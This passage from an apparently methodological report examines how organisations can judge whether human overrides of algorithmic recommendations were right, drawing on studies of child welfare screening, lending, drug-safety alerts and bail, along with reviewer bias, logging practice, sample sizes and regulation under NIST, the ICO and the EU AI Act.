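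A high score also doesn't mean that another investigation will help. Among the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year. A worker who decides against investigating such a child again may agree that the risk is high but think that another investigation would achieve little. A reviewer who compared decisions only with scores could mistake this reasonable decision for a bad override.

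The tool never recommended whether to investigate, so strictly speaking the workers had nothing to override. To compare them with the algorithm alone, Grimon and Mills imagined a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They took the children in the group without scores and divided them according to what the workers had done and what the rule would have done:

| Workers' decision | Rule's decision | What the researchers assumed |
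|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Harm as observed |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | Harm as observed |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | Harm no worse than observed, which favours the rule |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | Less harm than observed, by amounts the researchers varied |

Even with the assumption in its favour, the rule did slightly worse than workers who could see the scores, across all realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps. The difference could be due to chance. The evidence therefore suggests that the workers added something to the algorithm, but it is much weaker than the evidence that the algorithm helped them.

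Grimon and Mills also examined a milder policy, making investigations compulsory at the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers lacked the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. A compulsory rule might have helped workers who had no scores, but workers who could see the scores seem to have found most of the children it would have caught.

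Following the rule would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, without a correspondingly larger reduction in harm. An agency might reject the rule for that reason even if it predicted danger slightly better.

### Trials in lending and financial advice

Another design gives only some people the power to override. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies lenders with machine-generated credit scores. They gave a random half of the lenders a slider to adjust the score using their own judgment.

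This design measures the effect of being allowed to override, which includes more than the effect of the overrides themselves. Lenders with the slider may be more willing to use the scores, as Dietvorst and colleagues found in the laboratory, or spend more time on each decision. A blocking trial like Zalando's leaves out these effects because everyone in it still believes they can override the algorithm. An organisation deciding whether to abolish overrides needs to know the effects of both the permission and the overrides.

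Some newer lending trials compare people with algorithms but don't isolate overrides. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report in *Rise of the Machines* that, in a randomised experiment on car loans, an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come from the more complex or riskier ones, where one might expect human judgment to be most useful. The experiment doesn't show how underwriters would have done if they had seen the algorithm's decisions and changed only some of them.

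Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI system's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. If officers who weren't encouraged accepted nearly every recommendation, their results would be close to the algorithm's own, and the improvement would mean that the extra overrides were mostly good. If they already overrode the system often, the encouragement may instead have made the other officers choose their overrides more carefully.

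Another favourable result comes from investment advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a study conducted with a large European savings bank, compared advice from an AI system alone with advice over which a human banker had the final say. The findings went against the concern that bankers would override the system inefficiently.

In a non-randomised study of small-business loans, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to record as data, such as an impression of the borrower. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. An officer who knows something the AI doesn't may therefore still make bad overrides if, for instance, her pay depends on how many loans she approves.

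Su et al. (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, have registered a trial that would compare loan officers working alone, officers with an AI assistant, and the assistant alone. It would also test how well officers choose their overrides, by examining whether they follow the assistant when it is more accurate and ignore it when it is less accurate. Neither the Dane County trial nor the child protection trial could measure this directly.

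## Expert re-examination of past overrides

Researchers can ask specialists to read the files of past overrides and judge whether each one was right. This avoids having to cancel staff decisions at random, which few courts or hospitals would allow. It also needs no comparison group, and it can work when nobody knows how the other decision would have turned out. But the result is an opinion, so its value depends on who the reviewers are and what they know when they judge each override.

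Hospitals have used the method mainly on drug-safety alerts. When a physician orders a drug, software checks the order against rules about allergies, other drugs, doses, kidney function and age, and displays a warning if the order breaks one. A physician who goes ahead anyway has overridden the alert. Most of these studies work in roughly the same way:

1. A group of physicians, pharmacists or nurses agrees on criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines. Ordering a drug despite a recorded allergy may count as appropriate, for instance, if the patient has since taken it without a reaction.
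2. Two reviewers separately read the patient's record and apply the criteria to a sample of overrides.
3. They discuss any disagreements, and a third person settles those that remain.

### Overridden drug alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 such studies. Physicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers rated between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

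Four of the studies show how much the verdict varies with the type of alert. Nanji and colleagues studied outpatients, where physicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, and later inpatients. Wong and colleagues studied intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, first under the hospital's own alert system and then under a commercial replacement. With the replacement, physicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts, and reviewers rated 2,448 of those overrides. The table gives the share rated appropriate in each study:

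| Alert about | Outpatients | Inpatients | Intensive care, old system | Intensive care, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 92% | 97% | 94% | 83% |
| Interaction with another drug | 12% | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | not studied | not studied |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| Age | 39% | 26% | 57% | 14% |

Reviewers approved most overrides of allergy alerts in all four studies, often because the patient had tolerated the drug before. They usually rejected overrides of kidney alerts. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, physicians overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney alerts, and reviewers approved only 85 of the 289 overrides they examined. Most of those 85 were for patients whose kidney function had dipped only briefly, which a rule based on a single test result can't detect.

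Approval rates also depend on the criteria and the sample. Reviewers in the outpatient study approved 12% of the interaction overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* covered primary care in the same three years and shared several researchers, but its reviewers approved 68% of 496 interaction overrides. One might have expected a lower rate in the second study, because it sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. The reviewers may have applied different standards, or the interactions may have differed.

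### Alerts that are usually wrong

At the Boston hospital, the share of overrides of kidney alerts that were appropriate rose from 27% to 88%, most likely because the alerts got worse. Staff had tailored the old system over the years. The commercial system that replaced it produced about five times as many alerts, and half of its overridden kidney alerts were about electrolytes such as potassium chloride, which the old system had not flagged. Wong and colleagues considered these electrolyte alerts clinically insignificant, so a physician who overrode one was unlikely to be wrong.

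Age alerts in the new system show the reverse. Physicians followed nearly 98% of them, and reviewers approved only three of the 21 overrides.

A useful benchmark is how often the alerts were wrong, because someone who overrode alerts at random would be right that often. To measure this, reviewers must rate accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, as they did in two studies. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined rule-based alerts in a Seoul emergency department. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists in China checked past prescriptions with the help of a language model that flagged possible problems.

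| | Seoul, rule-based alerts | China, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts rated | 382 | 77 |
| Wrong alerts | 354 (93%) | 15 (19%) |
| Overrides | 355 (93%) | 11 (14%) |
| Overrides that were right | 340 (96%) | 10 (91%) |
| Correct alerts that people overrode | 15 of 28 | 1 of 62 |

Over 90% of overrides were right in both places, but only the Chinese pharmacists showed much skill. Random overrides would have been right 19% of the time there and 93% of the time in Seoul. The Seoul physicians responded appropriately to 353 alerts, and someone who ignored every alert would have done so 354 times. They also overrode more than half of the alerts that were correct. (Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the system as a whole may be better than this.)

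The pharmacists made ten good overrides and one bad one, so they reached nine more correct verdicts than the model alone. This raised accuracy across all 213 prescriptions from 93.0% to 97.2%.

Even a good system produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. In the Chinese sample, 29% of prescriptions had a problem. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% did, about two thirds of the model's flags would be wrong. Pharmacists' overrides would then look better even if their judgment hadn't improved.

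*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can also make overriding a habit. In the hospital data described in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023. At that rate, an override is almost no evidence of what the person thought of the case.

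### Harm after inappropriate overrides

The share of overrides rated appropriate gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a fatal one. Wong and colleagues therefore also looked for injuries from the drugs. In the study of the new system, they found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers who judged the injuries did not know how the overrides had been rated.

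The sixfold difference supports the ratings, but less strongly than its size suggests. Of the 56 injuries, 52 were only possible ones. Most of the serious injuries were a long QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that signals a risk of dangerous heart rhythms. The criteria for an appropriate override considered the QT interval before treatment, so a patient whose interval was already long was more likely to be counted as both an inappropriate override and an injury, even if the drug had no effect. The study also didn't compare these patients with similar ones whose physicians had followed the alert, so it can't show how much harm following the alerts would have prevented.

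### Wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to check overrides without a panel of experts. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records. It labelled the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to override that label.

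The county later discovered that the tool had misread some records, often as zeros, and so had displayed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, but the exceptions showed what workers did when the tool was wrong.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations tended to justify these choices, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score should have been higher and for 15% of the others.

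Workers corrected overestimates less well. They investigated 66% of all reports the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the highest scores, they were no less likely to investigate a report when its score was too high.

These results don't show that anyone noticed a wrong score. Workers who never looked at the scores would also have investigated more of the underestimated families, because those families were at higher risk. But the workers did not ignore the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of them, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. They seem to have treated the score as one piece of evidence among several.

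The hotline workers also had good evidence of their own. Like the social workers in the Colorado trial, they heard the allegation itself, and they could look up the records that the tool had misread. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, who failed to catch a model's worst errors, had no second source of this kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the hotline workers had learned the job before the tool arrived, and that newer staff might rely on it more.

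The power to overrule therefore serves partly to protect against software faults, and an audit of normal operation will miss that benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that overrides usually add one error per 100 cases but prevent 30 per 100 when the software is faulty. Allowing them reduces total errors if faults affect more than about 3% of cases. A review limited to months when the software worked would recommend abolishing overrides, which, if followed, would leave the organisation unprotected the next time the software failed.

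However, the recalculated score is only the tool's prediction, and it can be wrong about a child. A worker who investigated a family wrongly given a mandatory label may have had good reason to. The study is strong evidence that people with independent information can limit the damage from a fault, but it doesn't show whether their overrides of correctly calculated scores did more good than harm.

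### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers usually report how well reviewers agree as *kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each rate 90% of overrides appropriate. If each picked that 90% at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 91% of the time, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

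In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappa, which measures agreement between reviewers beyond chance, was very high, between 0.79 and 0.97. In Seoul it was 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant and only 0.28 for whether the physician had responded appropriately. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, as they were in Seoul, but the low value still means that the reviewers often disagreed about which few responses were mistakes.

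High agreement among reviewers shows that they apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria may be wrong. Reviewers usually belong to the same profession as the people they assess and have learned the same rules of thumb. A panel of probation officers might well approve of colleagues who raised low-risk people to the highest level, although in the federal records those people were arrested no more often than others with the same original level. Criteria taken from guidelines have a similar problem, because a physician who correctly departs from a poor guideline will get a bad rating.

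Reviewers also depend on what the file contains. If a physician noticed something important but didn't write it down, her override looks unjustified. A plausible note can make an unjustified override look justified. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overriding drug alerts, and reviewers often accepted it. But Poly and colleagues point out that nobody had confirmed that the physicians monitored the patients.

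### Knowing how the case ended

Because of *hindsight bias*, a reviewer who knows what happened next may find it hard to judge what the decision-maker could have foreseen. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes experiments in which people read about historical events such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who didn't know the result gave the British about a 34% chance of winning, on average. Those who read the same account but had just learned that the British won put the chance at 57%.

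Telling reviewers to disregard the outcome may not be enough. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they overestimated how much they would have foreseen. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat his experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

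*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the reviewer knows what the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) found it in five studies of undergraduates. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision higher if the patient survived, although the risk was the same. The first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the bias again.

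Knowing the outcome can also bias professionals' judgments of a decision. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions in written cases out of 10. Each case had two versions that differed only in the final sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or below meant insufficient performance, so a bad outcome alone brought the average score close to failing.

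For bail decisions, both biases would make reviewers judge lenient overrides too harshly, because only a release can lead to an arrest that makes the danger look obvious afterwards. A panel that knows the outcomes could therefore push judges to jail more people without improving the judges' predictions.

Outcomes are still valuable evidence in large numbers. One death after an operation with an 8% risk is weak evidence about the surgeon, but 25 deaths in 100 such operations suggest that something is wrong. A sensible review would analyse outcomes statistically across many overrides and hide them from anyone judging a single file.

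### Hiding the outcome and the source of the decision

Someone outside the panel can hide the outcome by removing everything added to the file after the decision. The same person can also remove the algorithm's recommendation and the final decision, because reviewers may favour a colleague over a machine, or the reverse. The reviewers then decide the case afresh, and the organisation compares their answer with the recommendation and the final decision. It helps to include cases that nobody overrode, because reviewers who know that every file contains a disagreement may look for it.

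The decision-maker's notes need more careful editing, because removing them entirely would take away the private information that might justify her override. If she wrote that a patient seemed confused and that she therefore overrode the alert, the reviewers need to see her observation but not her decision.

Some studies hide who made a decision but not the decision itself. In *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, senior physicians rated health insurance reviewers' decisions as appropriate, too lenient or too harsh without knowing who had made them. They never assessed cases from their own hospitals. These precautions reduce the risk of favouritism towards colleagues, but the assessors still saw each decision before forming their own view.

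Liu and colleagues had two senior pharmacists assess all 213 prescriptions separately, without seeing the junior pharmacists' or the language model's assessments, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then showed the panel the prescriptions it had passed but someone else had flagged, and the panel changed its mind about three.

The panel may have overlooked three real errors, or the flags may have swayed it. The second look was also one-sided, since the panel reconsidered only flagged prescriptions and so could add only errors that the junior pharmacists or the model had already claimed to find. Liu and colleagues kept the blind verdicts as their main standard and reported the revised ones separately, so readers can see how much the extra information changed the verdicts.

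## What an accountability review must settle and record beforehand

Expert panels and outcome statistics both depend on what the organisation saved at the time of the decision. If nobody stored the algorithm's original recommendation, a reviewer can't tell whether anyone overrode it. The organisation should also decide what counts as a good override before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, people who review their own colleagues may prefer whichever measure makes those colleagues look good.

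Suppose a hospital uses software that recommends admitting emergency patients or sending them home, and its doctors can overrule it. The hospital and its figures are invented. The hospital should settle four things in this order: what the review is for, which outcome counts, how bad each kind of mistake is, and which other aims doctors may pursue. The order matters because the hospital can't weigh two kinds of mistake until it has defined them, and the right definition depends on what it wants to find out.

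### The question

The hospital should choose which comparison to use before it calculates the results, because otherwise it may pick the figure that suits the policy it already wanted. If it is considering making the recommendations binding, it needs to know how the software would perform at its present threshold. If it wants to know whether doctors are better than the software at telling who is seriously ill, it should compare them at the same admission rate. The two comparisons can give different answers, which probably helps explain why the bail studies in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city seemed to disagree.

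The hospital also has to decide whether to judge its doctors as a group or individually. A rule for all doctors depends on the average effect of their overrides. Retraining particular doctors, or letting only the best ones override, requires a reliable result for each doctor, which takes far more data.

### The outcome and its time window

A good outcome measure is equally accurate whichever decision the doctor made, and the doctors under review don't control it. Readmission to the same hospital meets neither condition, because a patient who was unhappy about being sent home may go elsewhere next time, and the same doctors may decide whom to readmit. Death, or an emergency visit to any hospital in the region, would be a better measure.

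A time window of three days after the decision would miss slow infections, while a window of a year would include many illnesses unrelated to it, making any difference between good and bad overrides harder to detect. Every case needs a window of the same length, because otherwise the older cases will have had more time to go wrong.

A long follow-up window also limits the review to older decisions. Cohen and colleagues counted probationers' arrests over 24 months. A review that starts in January 2027 and uses the same window can't include decisions made after January 2025, and the software may have changed since then.

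The hospital should name one main outcome and list any others as secondary. If a reviewer tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a difference by luck alone.

### The cost of each mistake

The break-even share of right overrides depends on how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the other. If the hospital thinks that sending home a patient who needed a bed is nine times as bad as admitting one who didn't, the break-even share is 90% for discharges against the software's advice and 10% for admissions against it.

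The software's threshold already implies such a ratio. If its risk estimates are accurate and it recommends admission whenever the risk is above 10%, a missed patient counts as nine times as bad as a needless admission, because 10% × 9 equals 90% × 1. If the hospital uses a very different ratio, it should expect many disagreements and should probably move the threshold before blaming anyone for them.

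If people don't agree on a single ratio, they can write down a range, such as 3 to 15, and the reviewer can report whether the conclusion changes within it, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in Dane County. If it doesn't, the disagreement doesn't matter for the review.

### Aims the algorithm does not pursue

Suppose a doctor agrees with the software that an old man is in no medical danger, but keeps him in overnight because nobody is at home to look after him. A review that counts only medical emergencies would record a needless admission, although many hospitals would want her to admit him.

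The hospital should therefore decide in advance which aims, other than improving the predicted outcome, can justify an override, and ask doctors to record such an aim when they act on it. The reviewer can then exclude these cases from the test of prediction and report the resources they used, such as bed-nights. If the hospital lists the aims only after seeing the results, almost any bad override can be defended as compassionate. The law may also rule out some aims, as it did for the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied.

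The review should measure fairness separately, and the hospital should choose in advance which groups to compare. The review could compare patients with the same risk score and check whether doctors send some groups home against the software's advice more often than others. The same check is worth making on overrides made out of mercy, since doctors may be more merciful to people who resemble them.

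### What to log for each case

The hospital needs the same records for every case, including those in which the doctor followed the recommendation:

| Record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The recommendation and score before the doctor acted | If the doctor's decision overwrites them, no trace of the override remains |
| The software's version and threshold | An update can change which patients the doctors disagree about |
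| The data the software used | A reviewer can recalculate the score and detect a fault |
| What the doctor could see | She may not have seen the score, or may have seen a warning or explanation with it |
| The decision, and any later change to it | A colleague may have reversed it an hour later |
| The reason, including any standing rule that applied | It may contain private information, and it separates policy overrides from discretionary ones |
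| When the recommendation appeared and when the doctor decided | She may have made up her mind before seeing it |
| Who decided, and who had to approve | Otherwise a junior doctor may get the blame for a supervisor's choice |

The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County shows why the first three rows matter. Researchers could study how workers responded to wrong scores only because they had the scores that workers saw at the time and could recalculate them.

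The doctor should write down the reason for an override before anyone knows how the patient fared, because hindsight can bias a later account. A menu of reasons is quick to use and makes the answers easy to count, but people in a hurry may choose whatever is at the top. A short free-text box is better for information the algorithm lacks, such as "seemed confused, couldn't name the day". If only overrides require a reason, accepting the recommendation becomes the easier option. The hospital could reduce this bias towards accepting by also asking for a reason in a small random sample of accepted recommendations.

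Reviewers should interpret response times carefully, because a doctor who accepts a recommendation after two seconds may not have thought about it, or she may have examined the patient for half an hour before opening the screen.

### Sampling the recommendations people followed

A review can tell from the overrides alone whether the doctors did better than the software would have, since the two agree in every other case. But it can't tell from the overrides how many of the software's mistakes the doctors let through.

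Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations. The doctors override 50, and a blind panel finds that 30 of these overrides were right. The panel also examines a random 200 of the 950 recommendations that the doctors followed and finds that 14 (7%) were wrong, which suggests that about 67 of the 950 were wrong. The software therefore made about 97 mistakes, of which the doctors caught 30. If the panel had instead found no mistakes among the 200, it could conclude that the doctors had probably caught most of the software's mistakes. The hospital has much more to gain from better oversight in the first case, although the override records are identical in both.

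The estimate of 67 missed mistakes comes from a sample of 200 files, so the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 100. A hospital that wants a more exact figure would need to examine more files.

The panel examined every override but only about a fifth of the followed recommendations, so the reviewer has to count each followed recommendation in the sample 4.75 times. Without that weighting, the reviewer would count 44 wrong recommendations in 250 files, or 18%, when the software's real error rate is about 10%. The same correction lets the hospital examine a larger share of the cases where a missed mistake would be most serious, as long as it records each case's chance of being chosen.

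The hospital can also test its doctors with cases whose answers it already knows. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises in *Human review*, part of its AI audit toolkit. These exercises use deliberately misleading information to check that human reviewers make a meaningful contribution. In a hospital, wrong recommendations should appear only for practice patients. Doctors who realise they are being tested may be unusually careful.

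### Policy and discretionary overrides

A reviewer who mixes policy overrides with discretionary ones can miss both a bad rule and good judgment. Suppose a rule requires doctors to admit everyone over 85 who has had a fall, whatever the software recommends. In a year, the rule produces 100 overrides, of which 30 are right. The doctors make another 100 on their own judgment, of which 70 are right. Together, half of the overrides are right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding seems to make no difference, so the hospital might change nothing. The separate figures suggest it should change the rule and keep the discretion. In US federal probation, overrides for sex offences, which mostly followed policy, damaged the risk ranking far more than discretionary ones did.

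The findings about policy overrides should go to whoever wrote the policy, not to the doctors who followed it.

Staff labels are an unreliable way to separate the two, as the federal probation files showed. Having the software record which standing rules apply to each case would be more reliable. A reviewer could then also find cases in which a rule required an override but the doctor followed the recommendation.

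### Override rates

The override rate does not measure the quality of decisions, though managers may be tempted to use it that way because overrides are easy to count. Suppose the software is right in 95 of 100 cases and a doctor overrides five. Her override rate is 5% whether she corrected all five of the software's mistakes, making every decision right, or changed five correct recommendations, leaving only 90 decisions right. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because the recommendations may usually be wrong, as the drug alerts in Seoul were.

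A very low override rate may still be a reason to look more closely. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's early concern about people who "rubber-stamp" a system's recommendations, and how it wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI. A flagged reviewer may be inattentive or may have had a run of easy cases, and the accountability review can tell which only by examining those cases.

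Sudden changes in the override rate are also informative. If the rate doubles in the week after an update, the hospital should check the update. The hospital shouldn't set a target rate, because doctors could meet it by overriding more or fewer cases without choosing them any better.

### How many overrides a review needs

The number of overrides needed depends on how far the true share of right overrides is from the break-even share. Call the break-even share p₀ and the true share p₁. The usual formula is

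n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the overrides broke even, the reviewer would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%.

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, p₀ is 50%. Suppose only 40% of overrides are really right. The top of the fraction is 0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392, and dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194 overrides. Smaller differences require many more:

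| True share of right overrides | Overrides needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 47 |
| 40% | 194 |
| 45% | 783 |
| 48% | about 4,900 |

A reviewer with 200 overrides can detect serious harm from overriding but not slight harm, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the overrides are harmless.

If doctors override 5% of recommendations and half of those overrides are discretionary, the hospital needs nearly 7,800 patients to collect 194 discretionary overrides. Overrides with no visible outcome don't count toward the 194 until someone has found a way to judge whether they were right.

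The formula assumes that each override is a separate piece of evidence, but overrides by the same doctor tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction multiplies the number by

1 + (overrides per person − 1) × correlation

With 20 overrides per doctor and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the hospital needs about 380 overrides instead of 194. For the same total, it is better to include more doctors with fewer overrides each.

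Judging individuals is much harder. If a doctor was right in 10 of 20 overrides, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Among 50 doctors whose true rate is 50%, about three would be right in six or fewer of their 20 overrides, and about three in 14 or more. A hospital that retrained the bottom three and rewarded the top three would be responding to luck. To tell whether a doctor's true rate is 40% or 50%, it would need 194 of her overrides, which would take almost four years at 50 a year.

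### What official texts require

Official texts have more to say about letting people override an algorithm, and about keeping records, than about checking whether the overrides were right.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a playbook of voluntary suggestions for managing AI risks, which it plans to update. NIST suggests keeping audit logs and statistics on overrides, measuring how often they happen, and evaluating and documenting the results. It also advises organisations to evaluate their oversight practices "for validity and reliability" and to track outcomes for the people who operate the systems. An organisation could reasonably take this as advice to check whether overrides were right, but NIST doesn't say so directly here or explain how to do it. The part of NIST's *Manage* on monitoring systems in use lists overrides among the things a monitoring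 plan should include, but none of the actions suggested there is to check whether they were right.

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Such decisions require extra safeguards if they significantly affect a person. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Under the regulator's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), a person's involvement is meaningful only if they consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. The organisation should record how they were involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. This applies to making the decisions, so a later review can still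 use a sample.

Under this test, a person can be meaningfully involved in every decision and still make most of them worse. The ICO's audit toolkit comes closer to testing whether overrides were right. It tells organisations to log overrides with their reasons, document the sampling method and sample size for their tests, and report the results to senior management. It also warns that human reviewers can introduce errors, and recommends a process for re-reviewing decisions in case of "one rogue human reviewer". Finding and correcting reviewers' errors is among its optional suggestions. But it doesn't include a comparison of all the overrides with what the recommendations would have produced.

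Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. Article 12 requires the systems to record events automatically. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to appoint competent overseers and to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. None of the three articles requires anyone to check whether overrides were right.

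These duties don't apply yet. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 set their start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

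The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many reviews. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would have no logs to compare with arrests over 24 months, so it should base the retention period on the outcome window, as far as data protection law allows.

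## Estimating what would have happened without the override

Even complete logs can't show how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. A reviewer has to estimate this, and sometimes the evidence is too weak to show whether the judges or the algorithm did better.

### A court with 10,000 defendants

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 8,000 of a court's 10,000 defendants and detaining the other 2,000. The judges override it in both directions (the court and its figures are invented):

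| Recommendation | Judges' decision | Defendants | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 7,040 | 14% |
| Release | Detain (harsh override) | 960 | Unknown |
| Detain | Release (lenient override) | 1,080 | 28% |
| Detain | Detain | 920 | Unknown |

The judges release 8,120 people, of whom about 1,288 commit misconduct, a rate of 15.9%.

For a fair test of predictive skill, the algorithm must also release 8,120 people. It would release its original 8,000 and the next 120 in its ranking. Assume that 25% of those 120, or 30 people, would commit misconduct. About 986 of the 7,040 people whom both sides would release did so. If h is the share of the 960 detained people who would have committed misconduct, then

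algorithm's misconduct rate = (986 + 30 + 960 × h) / 8,120

The rate is 12.5% if none of the 960 would have committed misconduct and 24.3% if all of them would have. The judges' 15.9% lies between these limits, so the reviewer can't yet say whether the judges or the algorithm did better. Ten more years of the same records wouldn't help, because the judges' decisions would still leave the same kind of outcome unobserved.

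The two rates are equal when h is about 28%, so the reviewer only needs to know whether h is above or below that.

The judges may have had useful private information when they chose whom to detain, and the review is trying to find out whether they did. It therefore cannot assume that the 960 would have behaved like the 7,040, with a misconduct rate of 14%. That assumption would put the algorithm's rate at 14.2% and make the judges look worse.

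### Releasing a random sample

Suppose the court had released a random 200 of the 960, and 32 of them (16%) had committed misconduct. The reviewer could then estimate that about 154 of the 960 would have done so if released. The algorithm's rate would be about 14.4%, give or take 0.6 points for sampling error. The judges' rate is 1.5 points higher, so they did worse.

The assumption about the 120 further releases matters much less. Even if all 120 people had committed misconduct, the estimate of the algorithm's rate would rise only to 15.5%.

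A trial like this is easier to defend than one that randomises every disagreement. The court already knows how people behaved after lenient overrides, so it doesn't need to jail anyone for the study. The trial only releases people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. In this example, 168 people who would have been detained needlessly go free, and 32 others miss court or get arrested.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 32 do. A court could reasonably accept some missed court dates, but not a serious risk to a particular victim. The law must also allow both decisions, and the court should decide in advance when to stop the trial. The case for a trial is strongest when the jail is too full to hold everyone the judges want to detain, because some of them will go free anyway and a lottery is a fair way to choose who is released.

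Judges would probably want to exempt some defendants, which brings back part of the uncertainty. Suppose they exempt 300 of the 960 as too dangerous, and a random sample of the other 660 has a misconduct rate of 13%. The algorithm's overall rate is then between 13.6% and 17.3%, depending on how the 300 would have behaved. The judges do better than the algorithm only if more than about 62% of the exempted defendants would have committed misconduct. That seems unlikely for people with low risk scores, but the trial can't rule it out.

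A milder design sends a random half of the harsh overrides to a second judge, who may release the defendant. This is easier to justify, but the court learns only about the people the second judge releases.

### Narrowing the range without a trial

If no trial is possible, the reviewer can set a limit on how much the 960 differ from the 7,040. One way uses odds. A misconduct rate of 14% means odds of 14 to 86, or about 0.16. The reviewer assumes that the odds among the 960 are at most Γ times as high as this, and at least 1/Γ times as high:

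| Γ | Misconduct rate among the 960 | Algorithm's misconduct rate |
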